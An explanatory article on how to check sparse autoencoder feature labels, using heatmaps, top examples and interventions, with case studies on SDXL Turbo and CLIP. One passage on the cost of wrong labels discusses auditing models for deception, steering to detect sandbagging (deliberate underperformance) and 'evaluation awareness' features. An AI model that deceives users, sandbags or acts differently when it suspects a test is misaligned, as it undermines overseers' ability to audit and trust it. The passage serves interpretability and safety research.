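# Checking whether sparse feature labels are trustworthy: heatmaps, top examples and interventions

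## Sparse features, their labels and the three kinds of evidence

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a large learned dictionary whose entries are called features. Training gives each feature a direction and a rule for when it switches on, but no name, so a person or a language model has to examine how the feature behaves and give it a label, such as "Arabic script" or "errors in code". Researchers use these labels to read what a model is processing, to look for unwanted behaviour and to change what the model does. How far they can rely on a label depends on three kinds of evidence: heatmaps that show where the feature fires, the dataset examples on which it fires most strongly, and experiments that turn it up or down.

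### From neurons to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many image models read a picture as a grid of patches. At each layer the network holds a vector, a list of numbers, for every token or patch. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand the network by labelling each neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that no short label fits, because it responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

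One likely cause is superposition. A network can represent more things than it has neurons if each thing has its own combination of neurons, and this works as long as only a few of them are present in any one input. The units worth labelling would then be directions in the vector space, and an SAE is a way of searching for them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use a standard form. An encoder turns the activity vector **x** into one activation per feature:

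$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The weights **w**ᵢ and the bias bᵢ belong to feature i, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' decoder directions **d**ᵢ, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant **b**:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

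Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every activation, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In this example, the activity vector is **x** = (3, 4, 2) and the dictionary has four features. Each feature's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, and every bias is zero except feature 4's, which is −1.

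| Feature | Decoder direction | Encoder sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −0.2 | 0 |

Two features are active, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) gives exactly (3, 4, 2). Real dictionaries are much larger, and their reconstructions are only approximate. Bricken and colleagues mostly studied 4,096 features learned from a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. Labels describe features, so they don't cover any activity that an SAE fails to reconstruct.

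### One feature seen three ways

Among the features that Bricken and colleagues examined closely is one they label "Arabic script". It shows what each kind of evidence looks like.

A heatmap colours each token of a text, or each patch of an image, by the feature's activation there. For one Arabic-script feature, the colour covers every token of a short Arabic passage. In other passages, the feature doesn't fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a second Arabic-script feature fires in exactly those places. When the model splits an Arabic letter into two tokens, the first feature typically fires only on the last. Heatmaps are good for showing this kind of detail because they tie the feature to particular places in the input.

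A feature's top examples are the dataset items that activate it most strongly. To find them, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the feature's activation on every token and sort the tokens by activation. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in this model's training data but 98% of the tokens on which this feature's activation exceeds 5, so a list of top examples would contain almost nothing else. The list would not reveal that Arabic script makes up only 25% of the tokens that barely activate the feature.

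In an intervention, researchers change the feature inside the running model and record what happens to the output. The two common forms are ablation and steering. Ablation removes a feature's contribution, so ablating feature 1 turns the toy vector above from (3, 4, 2) into (0, 0, 2). Steering adds the feature's decoder direction multiplied by a number called the steering coefficient. Steering the original vector with feature 2 and a coefficient of 3 gives (3, 4, 5). The later layers then compute from the altered vector. Many researchers "clamp" or "pin" a feature to a chosen activation, which amounts to steering with a coefficient equal to the chosen activation minus the current one.

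When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature on the same short passage, the model's predictions of the Arabic tokens got worse and its prediction of a full stop got better. They also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, and pinned the feature at the highest activation they had seen for it. The model then produced text that fitted the label.

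Heatmaps and top examples are observational evidence. They record what the feature does on inputs that someone found or wrote, while the model runs as usual. Ablation and steering are interventions, in which the researcher sets the feature's value and observes the effect. The difference matters because an SAE learns only from the model's internal activity. Bricken and colleagues point out that its features could in theory reflect patterns in the training data that the network doesn't use. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes information that a model encodes from information that it uses. Observation can establish that information is encoded, but to test whether the model uses it, the paper proposes interventions on prompts such as "The year after Y is", where Y is some year. If a neuron carries the year, copying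 its value from a run on one year into a run on another should change the second run's answer to the first run's.

### Two claims behind one label

A label such as "Arabic script" can mean that the feature fires on Arabic script (an input-side label) or that it makes the model produce Arabic script (an output-side label). Both are true of the Arabic feature.

A feature can activate on text about one concept and promote a different concept when amplified. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it promotes the concept of war. Both descriptions are correct, and both are needed to see that the feature contributes the "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

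For some features, one side (input or output) is much harder to describe than the other. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model output words related to reputation. Its inputs have no simple description, because the feature fires wherever such a word is likely to come next, and an accurate input-side label would have to describe everything that makes such a word likely.

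The claim about inputs also has two parts, specificity and sensitivity. A feature is specific if the concept is usually present when the feature fires, and sensitive if the feature usually fires when the concept is present. The Arabic feature is highly specific at high activations, but it is less sensitive because it doesn't fire on some Arabic text that other features respond to.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt a strict definition of representation from the philosopher Freiesleben. Under this definition, part of a model represents a concept only if it activates on instances of the concept and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. Both conditions must hold for a label to be correct, but the usual way of producing labels addresses only the first.

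### How a feature gets its label

No one can read through millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models to label them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied this method to neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in May 2023, before SAEs were in wide use. They ran GPT-2 XL, a small language model, on about 50,000 text samples, according to Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 the 20 samples with the highest activations and asked for a short description to use as a label. To test this label, they had GPT-4 use only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of further text. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

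The team also devised an interventional score, which measures how much the model's output changes when the neuron's true activations are replaced with those predicted from its label, compared with replacing them with the neuron's average. The score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. This took a lot of compute, and the team mostly relied on the correlation. OpenAI, where the team worked, released labels for all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that most scored poorly. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI also acknowledged that the labels left out downstream effects. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might make a capital letter more likely to come next, or add one to a count of sentences.

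In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues applied the routine to SAE features. They drew examples from the whole range of activations, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if you see only their strongest activations. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a label for each feature and then used it to predict activations on 540 unseen tokens. Its predictions were much better for features than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the same label to judge whether the feature makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%. Labels written from inputs therefore carried some information about outputs, though in this one-layer model features act on the output almost directly.

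Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a production model in May 2024 and treated specificity and influence on behaviour as separate claims to prove. To test specificity, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating texts matched each of a few chosen labels. To test influence on behaviour, they steered the model. In one case, which Ronge and colleagues recount, they asked Claude for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street. Claude normally advised walking, but with a "transit infrastructure" feature clamped to five times its maximum activation, it advised walking across the bridge.

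Most later work has simplified the scoring. Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier that should separate text on which the feature fires from text on which it does not. In their pipeline a language model sees 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and writes the label. In the test they call detection, a second model reads the label and some unseen passages and picks out those that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marks in a passage are on the right tokens. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write the resulting automated interpretability score as a plain proportion:

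$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{passages predicted correctly}}{\text{passages tested}}$$

In *C²R* (2026), a paper on SAE training, for instance, a model writes each label from 15 samples and a judge model tests it on 15 unseen ones. If the judge got 12 of the 15 right, the label would score 0.8. A feature may fire on fewer than one passage in ten thousand, so a judge could score almost perfectly on random text by always answering that the feature doesn't fire. Testers therefore add passages on which it fires.

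Labels can fail such a test by being too broad or too narrow. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. One of several weaknesses in automated scores is that random negative passages seldom show that the first label is too broad, because few of them contain "stop".

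Newer versions add rounds of testing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, have an AI agent propose competing labels and test them on prompts written to distinguish between them. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that writes separate input-side and output-side labels and scores each on its own evidence. But interpretation of features is still mostly correlational, according to *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), and steering, when it is done at all, tends to come after someone has chosen the label.

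### What a wrong label costs

Mistaken labels can do harm because researchers now pick features by label to audit models and to control them, and these two uses depend on different claims.

An audit needs labels that correctly describe which inputs activate each feature. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, describes an earlier study of models that became broadly harmful after further training. The study first compared a model before and after that training and selected the features whose activations had changed most. Such a list is useful to an investigator only to the extent that the features' labels are accurate. Poor sensitivity is probably the more dangerous fault. If a feature labelled "deception" fired only on stories about con artists, it would stay inactive while the model misled a user, and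 the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model was not being deceptive.

Using a feature to control a model requires evidence of how the feature affects outputs. Huang and colleagues note that if a label has no causal backing, changing the part of the model it describes will not change behaviour. Something like this happened in *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging*, a forum post about models that deliberately underperform. The experiment used a system prompt to induce underperformance, then steered features chosen by their automatic labels to see whether the lost ability came back. Steering a feature labelled "Expressing or achieving the best/optimal performance" had no significant effect at any strength tried. This result alone can't show whether the label was wrong, or was right about the inputs that activate the feature but irrelevant to its effect on outputs.

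Some projects need both claims. *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3*, another forum post, used features for "evaluation awareness" both to judge how strongly the model suspected a test and to steer its behaviour. Ronge and colleagues see a particular risk in this double use. Because labels come from automated readings of activations, researchers rely on steering to confirm them, and they also hope to use steering for safety. If its effects are erratic, they lose both a means of controlling the model and their check on the labels.

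## All three kinds side by side: features of an image generator

Intervening on a feature in an image generator produces a picture, which can be shown beside the feature's heatmap and top examples so readers can check whether all three fit the same label. In *Unpacking SDXL Turbo* (2024), Surkov, Wendler and colleagues presented them this way, one row per feature, for the open text-to-image model SDXL Turbo. They published an extended version as *One-Step is Enough* (2025).

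### The model and its features

SDXL Turbo is a diffusion model. It makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise, guided by a written prompt. Most diffusion models need many steps, but SDXL Turbo can finish in one, so there is only a single pass through the network to study. Eleven blocks of the network take in the prompt. Surkov and colleagues ablated each block in turn and chose the four with the largest effect on the picture: down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1, listed in the order the model runs them.

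Each block receives a vector for every patch in a 16 × 16 grid and adds an update to it. The team ran the model on 1.5 million prompts and trained one SAE per block on these updates, so a feature is part of what the block adds. The examples below come from early SAEs with 5,120 features, at most 10 of which can be active at each patch. SAEs of this size explain between 59% and 74% of the variance in the updates, depending on the block.

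### How the team produces a row

Let fᵢ(p) be the activation of feature i at patch p, and let **d**ᵢ be the feature's decoder direction. The heatmap shows fᵢ(p) for all 256 patches, enlarged to the size of the generated image and laid over it. Red marks the highest activation, and blue marks the lowest activation above zero.

To find top examples, the team ranks generated images by the feature's average activation over all N patches:

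$$a_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} f_i(p)$$

Averaging favours features that cover a large area. If a feature has an activation of 2 on half of one image and 20 on four patches of another, the averages are 1 and about 0.3, so the second image ranks lower although its peak is ten times as high. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) recommends the mean for low-level concepts, which spread over the whole picture, and the maximum for objects, which usually occur in one place. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) likewise treats the mean as the amount of a feature in an image and the maximum as its peak strength.

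The choice of how to rank images probably matters more for some blocks than for others. EPFL's project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, reports that activation is scattered in down.2.1 and up.0.1 but concentrated in mid.0 and up.0.0. One up.0.0 feature fires on the buttons of a suit. Ranking by average activation will tend to put close-ups of buttons above full-length portraits, and someone who sees only the top examples could mistake "close-up" for part of the feature's meaning. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of newer image generators, avoids this by ranking images by their single strongest patch.

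The first of the study's two interventions turns a feature up or down in proportion to its own activation:

$$\mathbf{u}'(p) = \mathbf{u}(p) + \beta\, f_i(p)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **u**(p) is the block's update at patch p, and β is a strength the researcher sets. This is steering with a coefficient that varies from patch to patch. Setting β to −1 would ablate the feature. In the rows discussed below, β is −6 or 6, which takes an activation of 2 to −10 or 14. An SAE never assigns a negative activation, so a β of −6 removes the feature and also pushes the model in the opposite direction. As a result, the picture may show the opposite of a concept instead of its absence.

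The formula also adds nothing wherever the feature's activation is zero, so changes start in the region coloured on the heatmap. Some of the overlap in location between the heatmap and the intervention's effects is therefore built in, and only the kind of change is independent evidence for the label.

The second intervention runs the model on an empty prompt and replaces the block's whole update with one feature:

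$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{out}}(p) = \mathbf{h}_{\text{in}}(p) + \gamma\, k\, \mu_i\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector **h**ᵢₙ(p) enters the block and **h**ₒᵤₜ(p) leaves it. The team measured μᵢ, the feature's average activation when it is active, on 50,000 examples. The factor k is the number of features that the SAE allows at each patch, here 10. Multiplying by k compensates for the features that are now off. With the strength γ at its normal value of 1, every patch receives ten times μᵢ, which is far from normal running conditions.

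An empty prompt is useful because neither the heatmap nor prompt wording can explain what appears. With the same starting noise and no intervention, the model produces something like a nature scene in greens and browns. If intervening on the feature produces a recognizable object instead, the feature must have contributed it. EPFL's page uses these pictures as previews of features, and *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses visual changes from interventions to choose between possible meanings of a feature.

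### The professor sloth

The study's main example is a prompt for a film-like picture of a sloth who is a professor, in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. For each block, the team shows the features with the highest average activation on this prompt, so the selection also favours features that cover a large area.

The three kinds of evidence agree most clearly in down.2.1, which seems to control the composition of the picture. Feature 1674 fires on the chains of lights in the background, and turning it down removes them. Feature 4608 does the same for the umbrellas and tents, and feature 4539 for the sloth's face, which looks like a character from a 3D animation. Turning these features up makes the same elements more distinct. Their top examples also fit, and activating features from this block on the empty prompt often produces a picture with related content. A reader would give each of these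 three features roughly the same label from any one column.

Turning down feature 4751, which the paper links to the tuxedo, changes the type of suit but doesn't remove it. This supports a label about a kind of clothing more than one about clothing in general. The heatmap alone could not have distinguished between the two labels.

The heatmap for feature 2881 is misleading. It colours the suit, so the obvious label would be "suit" or "tuxedo". But the top examples show characters in festive scenes, some of them in masquerade, and the paper links the feature to "party". In this picture, the suit happens to occupy the same patches as the festive character. A heatmap for a single image is weak evidence for a label because many things can share the same patches. The coloured patch may not contain what caused the activation, because each patch's vector also carries information from elsewhere in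 the picture.

In up.0.1, which seems to handle style, positive and negative interventions often have opposite effects. Feature 500 adds light or shadow, and feature 3936 makes things blue or orange, depending on the sign of β. Since activations are never negative, heatmaps and top examples cover only one effect in each pair. A label based on them could correctly describe that effect but omit the other one the decoder direction can produce. On the empty prompt, features from this block produce texture-like pictures.

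The features of up.0.0 add local details. Their top examples and heatmaps suggest specific labels, such as party decorations (3603), the upper part of a tent (5005), buttons on a suit (775), an animal's lower jaw (153) and collars (1550). All five features have the expected effect when the team turns them up or down.

The empty prompt is a poor test for this block because it yields abstract pictures that are hard to relate to the other columns, even for features that work well on the sloth. The paper concludes that these features are effective only in a suitable context. This is plausible, since a feature that adds buttons to a suit needs an image that contains one. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence against a label unless the researcher has tried it on an input where the label predicts an effect.

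The largest gap between observation and intervention is in mid.0. Feature 4755 fires on the lower right part of faces, 4235 on the left part of animal faces, 1388 on people in the background and 5102 along the left border of the main object. The heatmaps and top examples mostly agree and are specific enough to support these labels. But most interventions have subtle effects, and turning features on with an empty prompt barely changes the picture, so the paper omits those pictures.

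The authors suspect that mid.0 encodes more abstract information, such as position and the relations between objects. They trained a simple classifier to predict a patch's position from the vectors that enter the block, and it was right about 98% of the time. This shows that the vectors contain position information, but not that later blocks use it. Huang and colleagues drew the same distinction between encoding and using for language models. For now, feature 5102 has a reasonable input-side label, "left border of the main object", but no output-side label.

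The researchers had chosen these features because they were active on a single prompt, which is a small sample. They therefore also examined the first and last few features of each SAE, which amount to a random sample because training starts from random weights. These features supported their earlier impressions, although the blocks' roles looked less distinct. For example, one feature in up.0.1, the "style" block, affected dogs' eyes.

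### Measuring similarity between images

To go beyond examples, the researchers used CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors that are close together when their content is similar. For each feature, they drew ten images at random from the 5% with the highest average activation and used CLIP to measure how similar the images were to one another. They did the same for single neurons. The table also shows how much the pictures change when β is 5, both in the area where the feature is active and in the area where it is not. This change is the summed difference in red, green and blue values per pixel, out of a possible 765.

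| Block | Image similarity, features | Image similarity, neurons | Change in picture, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 101.4 / 78.7 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 33.2 / 15.2 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 63.6 / 23.3 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 68.6 / 21.9 |

Random images score 0.57 and images from the same prompt 0.89. The top images of a typical down.2.1 feature score about 60% of the way from the first figure to the second. The 2024 version of the paper gave 0.71 for down.2.1 and 0.50 for random images. The absolute numbers evidently depend on the similarity measure, but the gap between down.2.1 and random images hardly changed.

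The result is evidence that most features respond to something coherent. It doesn't show whether a particular label is correct, because ten pictures can resemble each other for many reasons. It also leaves out the 95% of activating images with lower averages, which can be quite different from the top ones, as weaker examples were for the Arabic feature in Bricken and colleagues' language model.

Mid.0 has the lowest similarity, though it is well above chance, and its advantage over neurons is only 0.03. Judging by the first number in each row, interventions in mid.0 change the picture about a third as much as those in down.2.1. This supports the observation from the sloth example that the top examples in mid.0 share content but the features have little influence on the picture.

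The caption of the paper's table contradicts the text about the two numbers in the last column. According to the caption, the first number is the change outside the active area and the second is the change inside it. Turning up a feature in up.0.1 would then change the picture by 68.6 outside the area and only 21.9 inside. But the paper concludes from the same numbers that the effects in up.0.0 and up.0.1 are stronger inside. The caption probably has the order reversed, since the intervention adds nothing to patches where the feature is inactive.

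If the first number refers to the active area, the change inside that area is about three times as large as the change outside it for up.0.1, but only 1.3 times as large for down.2.1. In down.2.1, then, a heatmap shows where the feature fires but is a poor guide to how far its effects reach. The block runs early, and later blocks can spread a local change over the whole composition.

### Testing captions against interventions

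The paper also tests whether labels written from observation predict the result of an intervention. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, captioned the features of down.2.1. For each feature, it received some pictures in which the feature was inactive, a series with rising average activation, and the pictures with the highest averages. It also received copies of the activating pictures that hid the regions where the feature was weak or inactive. GPT-4o therefore had both heatmaps and top examples but no interventions, so its captions are input-side labels.

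Captions range from concrete, like "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses", to vague, like "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". Several concrete captions may fit the same feature. GPT-4o captioned feature 1 "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs", EPFL's page describes it as kitchen islands, and the team's slides for *One-Step is Enough* have "kitchen tables". All three are plausible because the top examples include a kitchen with an island and bar stools, but they imply different things about where the heatmap should be red and what should appear in an intervention.

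The authors then used CLIP to compare each caption with four sets of pictures:

| Pictures compared with the caption | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Random images | 0.12 |
| Empty prompt with the feature turned on | 0.19 |
| The feature's top images | 0.21 |
| Images generated from the caption itself | 0.25 |

The captions match the empty-prompt pictures almost as well as they match the images GPT-4o derived them from. This is the study's best evidence that the three kinds of evidence agree, because GPT-4o derived the captions without using the interventions.

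However, these results are averages, and they don't establish that the features with good captions are also the ones with predictable effects. Scores vary from feature to feature, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for the top images and 0.04 for the empty-prompt pictures. A caption could fit a feature's top images well and its empty-prompt pictures badly, or the reverse. The language-model feature that fires on business competition and promotes talk of war has a similar mismatch. Random images are also an easy comparison. A harder test would be whether a caption about sneakers fits its own feature's picture better than the pictures made by other features for shoes and clothing.

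The third measurement is of sensitivity. For each caption, the researchers took the 100 most similar prompts in their collection, generated pictures from them and counted how often the feature was active.

| Share of the picture on which the feature is active | Prompts similar to the caption | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0% | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| More than 10% | 0.40 | 0.003 |
| More than 30% | 0.27 | 0.001 |

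A feature is ten times as likely to activate on a suitable prompt as on a random one, but on average it fails to activate in 40% of the pictures where it should. The paper suggests two explanations, that some captions are wrong or imprecise and that SDXL Turbo doesn't always draw what the prompt describes. The second would not be a fault in the label. The stricter thresholds are also a poor test of features for small things. The last one requires a feature to be active on at least 77 of the 256 patches, and glasses rarely cover that much of a picture of someone wearing them. Features vary greatly here, with standard deviations of 0.30 to 0.34, so the average describes few of them well.

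### The limits of these scores

All the caption results come from down.2.1. The authors tried the same method on the other three blocks, where the features have subtler effects, and found the captions unsatisfactory. So the caption experiment covers the block where the examples already agreed best, and leaves out mid.0, where observation and intervention give different results, and up.0.0, where features need a suitable context to have their effect. The authors also doubt that a few short sentences can describe what most visual features do. We can't assume that the close match between 0.19 and 0.21 is typical of the whole model.

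CLIP similarity is also a coarse measure. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) used CLIP to compare a photograph with a short, correct description and with the same description plus a false detail. The correct description scored higher only 34.0% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that CLIP performed close to chance when it had to match a picture to either "orange square and blue triangle" or the same words with the colours swapped. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), the concept "dog" dropped out of the main concepts in CLIP's vector for a picture when the dog moved from the centre to the edge.

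These weaknesses affect the distinctions a label has to make. A caption that adds a wrong detail to the right object might score as well as an accurate one, or better. A feature for the left side of faces could score much the same as a feature for faces. The study's own results give a small reason for caution, since the empty-prompt pictures from up.0.1 scored 0.20 for similarity to the word "texture", while photographs from a dataset of real textures scored 0.18. The scores can show that captions are broadly on the right subject, but someone still has to look at the rows to check the wording.

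### Using features to edit pictures

The 2025 version of the study adds RIEBench, a benchmark that tests features by using them to edit images. Each test has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a bunny with big eyes and a pig with big eyes. The model runs on both, and a segmentation program marks the relevant region in each picture. The researchers then select features by comparing activations in the two runs, and copy them from the pig run into the bunny run. The demonstration on EPFL's page transfers between 1 and 64 features. RIEBench includes nine kinds of edit, among them changes of colour, pose, material and background.

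The results fit the roles the researchers had inferred from individual rows. According to their slides, down.2.1 is the block for changing style or adding an object, up.0.1 for changing colour or texture, and up.0.0 for changing details. In one frequent failure, the researchers tried to delete a laptop from a picture of a lion at a table, and the laptop reappeared in another place. Removing features where the heatmap locates an object may therefore not remove the model's representation of it as part of the picture.

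RIEBench shows that features influence the output, but it doesn't test labels, because it selects features by their activations in a pair of runs, which doesn't require knowing what they mean. D-Scope comes closer to testing labels. Xu and colleagues summarize each feature by the 64 image patches that activate it most strongly, each from a different image. Given a request such as "red dress", they choose the feature whose patches best match the words and steer with its decoder direction inside the region of the dress. If top examples were a poor guide to effects, this steering should mostly fail.

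The researchers ran 1,000 test cases on two image generators and the teacher model for one of them. With every SAE they tried, the target region moved towards the request on average. The best SAEs achieved between 78% and 86% of the improvement from a reference direction computed with access to a picture of the desired result. But the researchers used whichever steering strength scored highest in each case, which inflates the score of any direction. They also measured success with a model related to CLIP.

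A search for "red dress" could return a feature for dresses in general, because patches showing red dresses fit either feature. When Xu and colleagues subtracted the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" before searching, the average improvement rose by 40% or more on two of the three models and by 11% on the third. The subtraction did not consistently reduce unwanted changes elsewhere in the picture. They suggest this is because they select a feature by what activates it, while its side effects depend on what its decoder direction adds to the model's activations.

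## Heatmaps: where a feature fires and what makes it fire

A heatmap shows where a feature fires, and people usually infer from it what the feature detects. This often works. If the heatmap colours the faces in picture after picture, "human face" is probably the right label. But in the deeper layers a patch's vector can hold information from anywhere in the picture, so the coloured patch may be far from whatever caused the activation.

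### How information moves between patches

In a vision transformer, a common type of image model, each patch starts with a vector computed from its own pixels. The attention step in each layer then adds information from other patches. In simplified form, it changes the vector **h**(p) at patch p to

$$\mathbf{h}'(p) = \mathbf{h}(p) + \sum_q \alpha(p,q)\,V\,\mathbf{h}(q)$$

The sum runs over all patches q. The weight α(p, q) sets how much patch p takes from patch q, and the weights for each p add up to 1. V is a learned matrix that determines what information the patches pass on.

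Suppose a picture shows pills spilled on a floor. Only the information passed on by the pills patch affects a certain feature, and it adds 10 to the feature's activation when the attention weight is 1. The floor patch attends to the pills patch with a weight of 0.6, and the floor's own vector adds 1, so the feature's activation on the floor is 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7. The pills patch attends to itself with a weight of only 0.1, and its own vector adds nothing, so its activation is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The heatmap is bright on the floor and faint on the pills, although 6 of the floor's 7 came from the pills patch.

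A deep layer comes after many such steps. SDXL Turbo also uses attention, so its heatmaps have the same ambiguity.

### Tracing an activation back to the picture

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found real cases like this in CLIP. They trained an SAE on each layer of one of CLIP's image encoders, using patches of photographs from ImageNet. One feature, which they call "Despair", activates most strongly on a patch of background floor. When they traced that activation back to the picture, they found that patches showing spilled pills contributed most to it.

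The tracing is a form of input attribution. Their preferred method, AttnLRP, treats the activation as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it up while working backwards through the network. It first divides the relevance among the numbers that went into the feature's encoder sum, giving more to those that contributed more. It then does the same at each earlier layer, and at each attention step it sends relevance back to the patches the information came from, until every patch of the picture has a score. In the toy example, the floor's activation of 7 would divide into 1 for the floor and 6 for the pills. Real networks also contain steps where relevance doesn't divide so neatly, and the scores depend on the rules a method uses for those steps.

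For "Despair", the attribution map is more useful than the heatmap, because no one would guess that label from the bare floor the heatmap highlights. But it doesn't prove the label is right. Han and colleagues write that the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face, but their evidence for this is the attribution maps. A direct check would be to remove the face and the pills in turn and see whether the activation disappears each time. Pills and a frown would also fit "illness" or "overdose", so someone still has to decide what the highlighted regions have in common.

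Another feature at first seems to respond to open mouths. Attribution shows that it also depends on the eyes and nose, so "roaring face" is a better label. The heatmap was roughly in the right place but showed only part of what the feature depends on.

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, describes more cases. In the best example, the brightest patches for a feature in layer 22 seem to fall at arbitrary places. The attribution maps highlight three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. The label "three" fits all of these, and it is hard to think of anything else they share. For a feature in layer 20, the brightest patches come from scenes with knights, so the feature could be responding to knights, armour or the setting. Attribution concentrates on the metal surfaces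 of the armour.

### The insertion test

Han and colleagues used an insertion test to check whether attribution finds the patches that matter to a feature's activation. They started with a blank image and added patches from the original one at a time, beginning with the patch that a method ranked highest, and measured the feature's activation after each addition. A good ranking should restore the activation after only a few patches.

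The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is in effect the average activation during the test. For example, suppose the complete picture gives an activation of 10. One ranking produces activations of 6, 9, 10 and 10 as each quarter of the patches is added, and another produces 1, 2, 5 and 10. The averages are 8.75 and 4.5, so the first ranking is better.

Han and colleagues compared the ranking a heatmap gives, from the brightest patch to the dimmest, with rankings from four attribution methods:

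- **Gradients** measure how much the activation would respond to a tiny change in each patch.
- **Integrated Gradients** adds up such measurements while the picture fades in from a baseline, often a blank image.
- **KernelSHAP** hides many different sets of patches and estimates each patch's contribution from the results.
- **AttnLRP** shares out relevance as described above.

Ranking by attribution restored the activation much faster than ranking by the heatmap across the layers, and AttnLRP did best. Attribution helped a little even with features whose bright patches match their meaning. Kim and colleagues report the same test on the same encoder, with Integrated Gradients a close second. They say, a little more cautiously, that attribution "generally outperforms" ranking by activation.

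This is good evidence that the brightest patches are often not the ones a feature depends on most, but weaker evidence that any particular attribution map is complete. Insertion tests whether a set of patches is enough to produce the activation, and a different set might also be enough. Researchers have to delete patches from the full picture to find out which ones are necessary.

### How common the mismatch is

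Han and colleagues also counted how many of the first 100 features in each layer had their brightest patches in a different place from the patches that attribution identified. They found few before layer 9, and all of those fired only on the class token, an extra vector that the model uses to summarize the whole picture and that doesn't correspond to any patch. The share rose sharply in later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22. One would expect this pattern if attention gradually mixes information from different patches.

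The trend is more convincing than the exact figure. A count of 14 in a sample of 100 features is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 22%. The sample may also be unrepresentative. These were Matryoshka SAEs, whose earliest features are trained to reconstruct the model's activity without the later ones, so the first 100 are probably more general than the rest. The researchers also judged by eye whether the places in each heatmap and attribution map matched, which they acknowledge is subjective, and the attribution map could itself be wrong. Kim and colleagues repeat that such features are rare in early layers and more common in deep ones, but they give no new count.

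### Features that fire around an object or outside the picture

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide independent support, using a different model and a different way of finding causes. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, they trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2, an image model that learned from unlabelled pictures. For several kinds of animal, one of the three features that contributed most to recognizing it was what they call an "Elsewhere" feature. In a picture of a rabbit, this feature fires across the surroundings but not on the rabbit, and it doesn't fire at all if the rabbit is absent.

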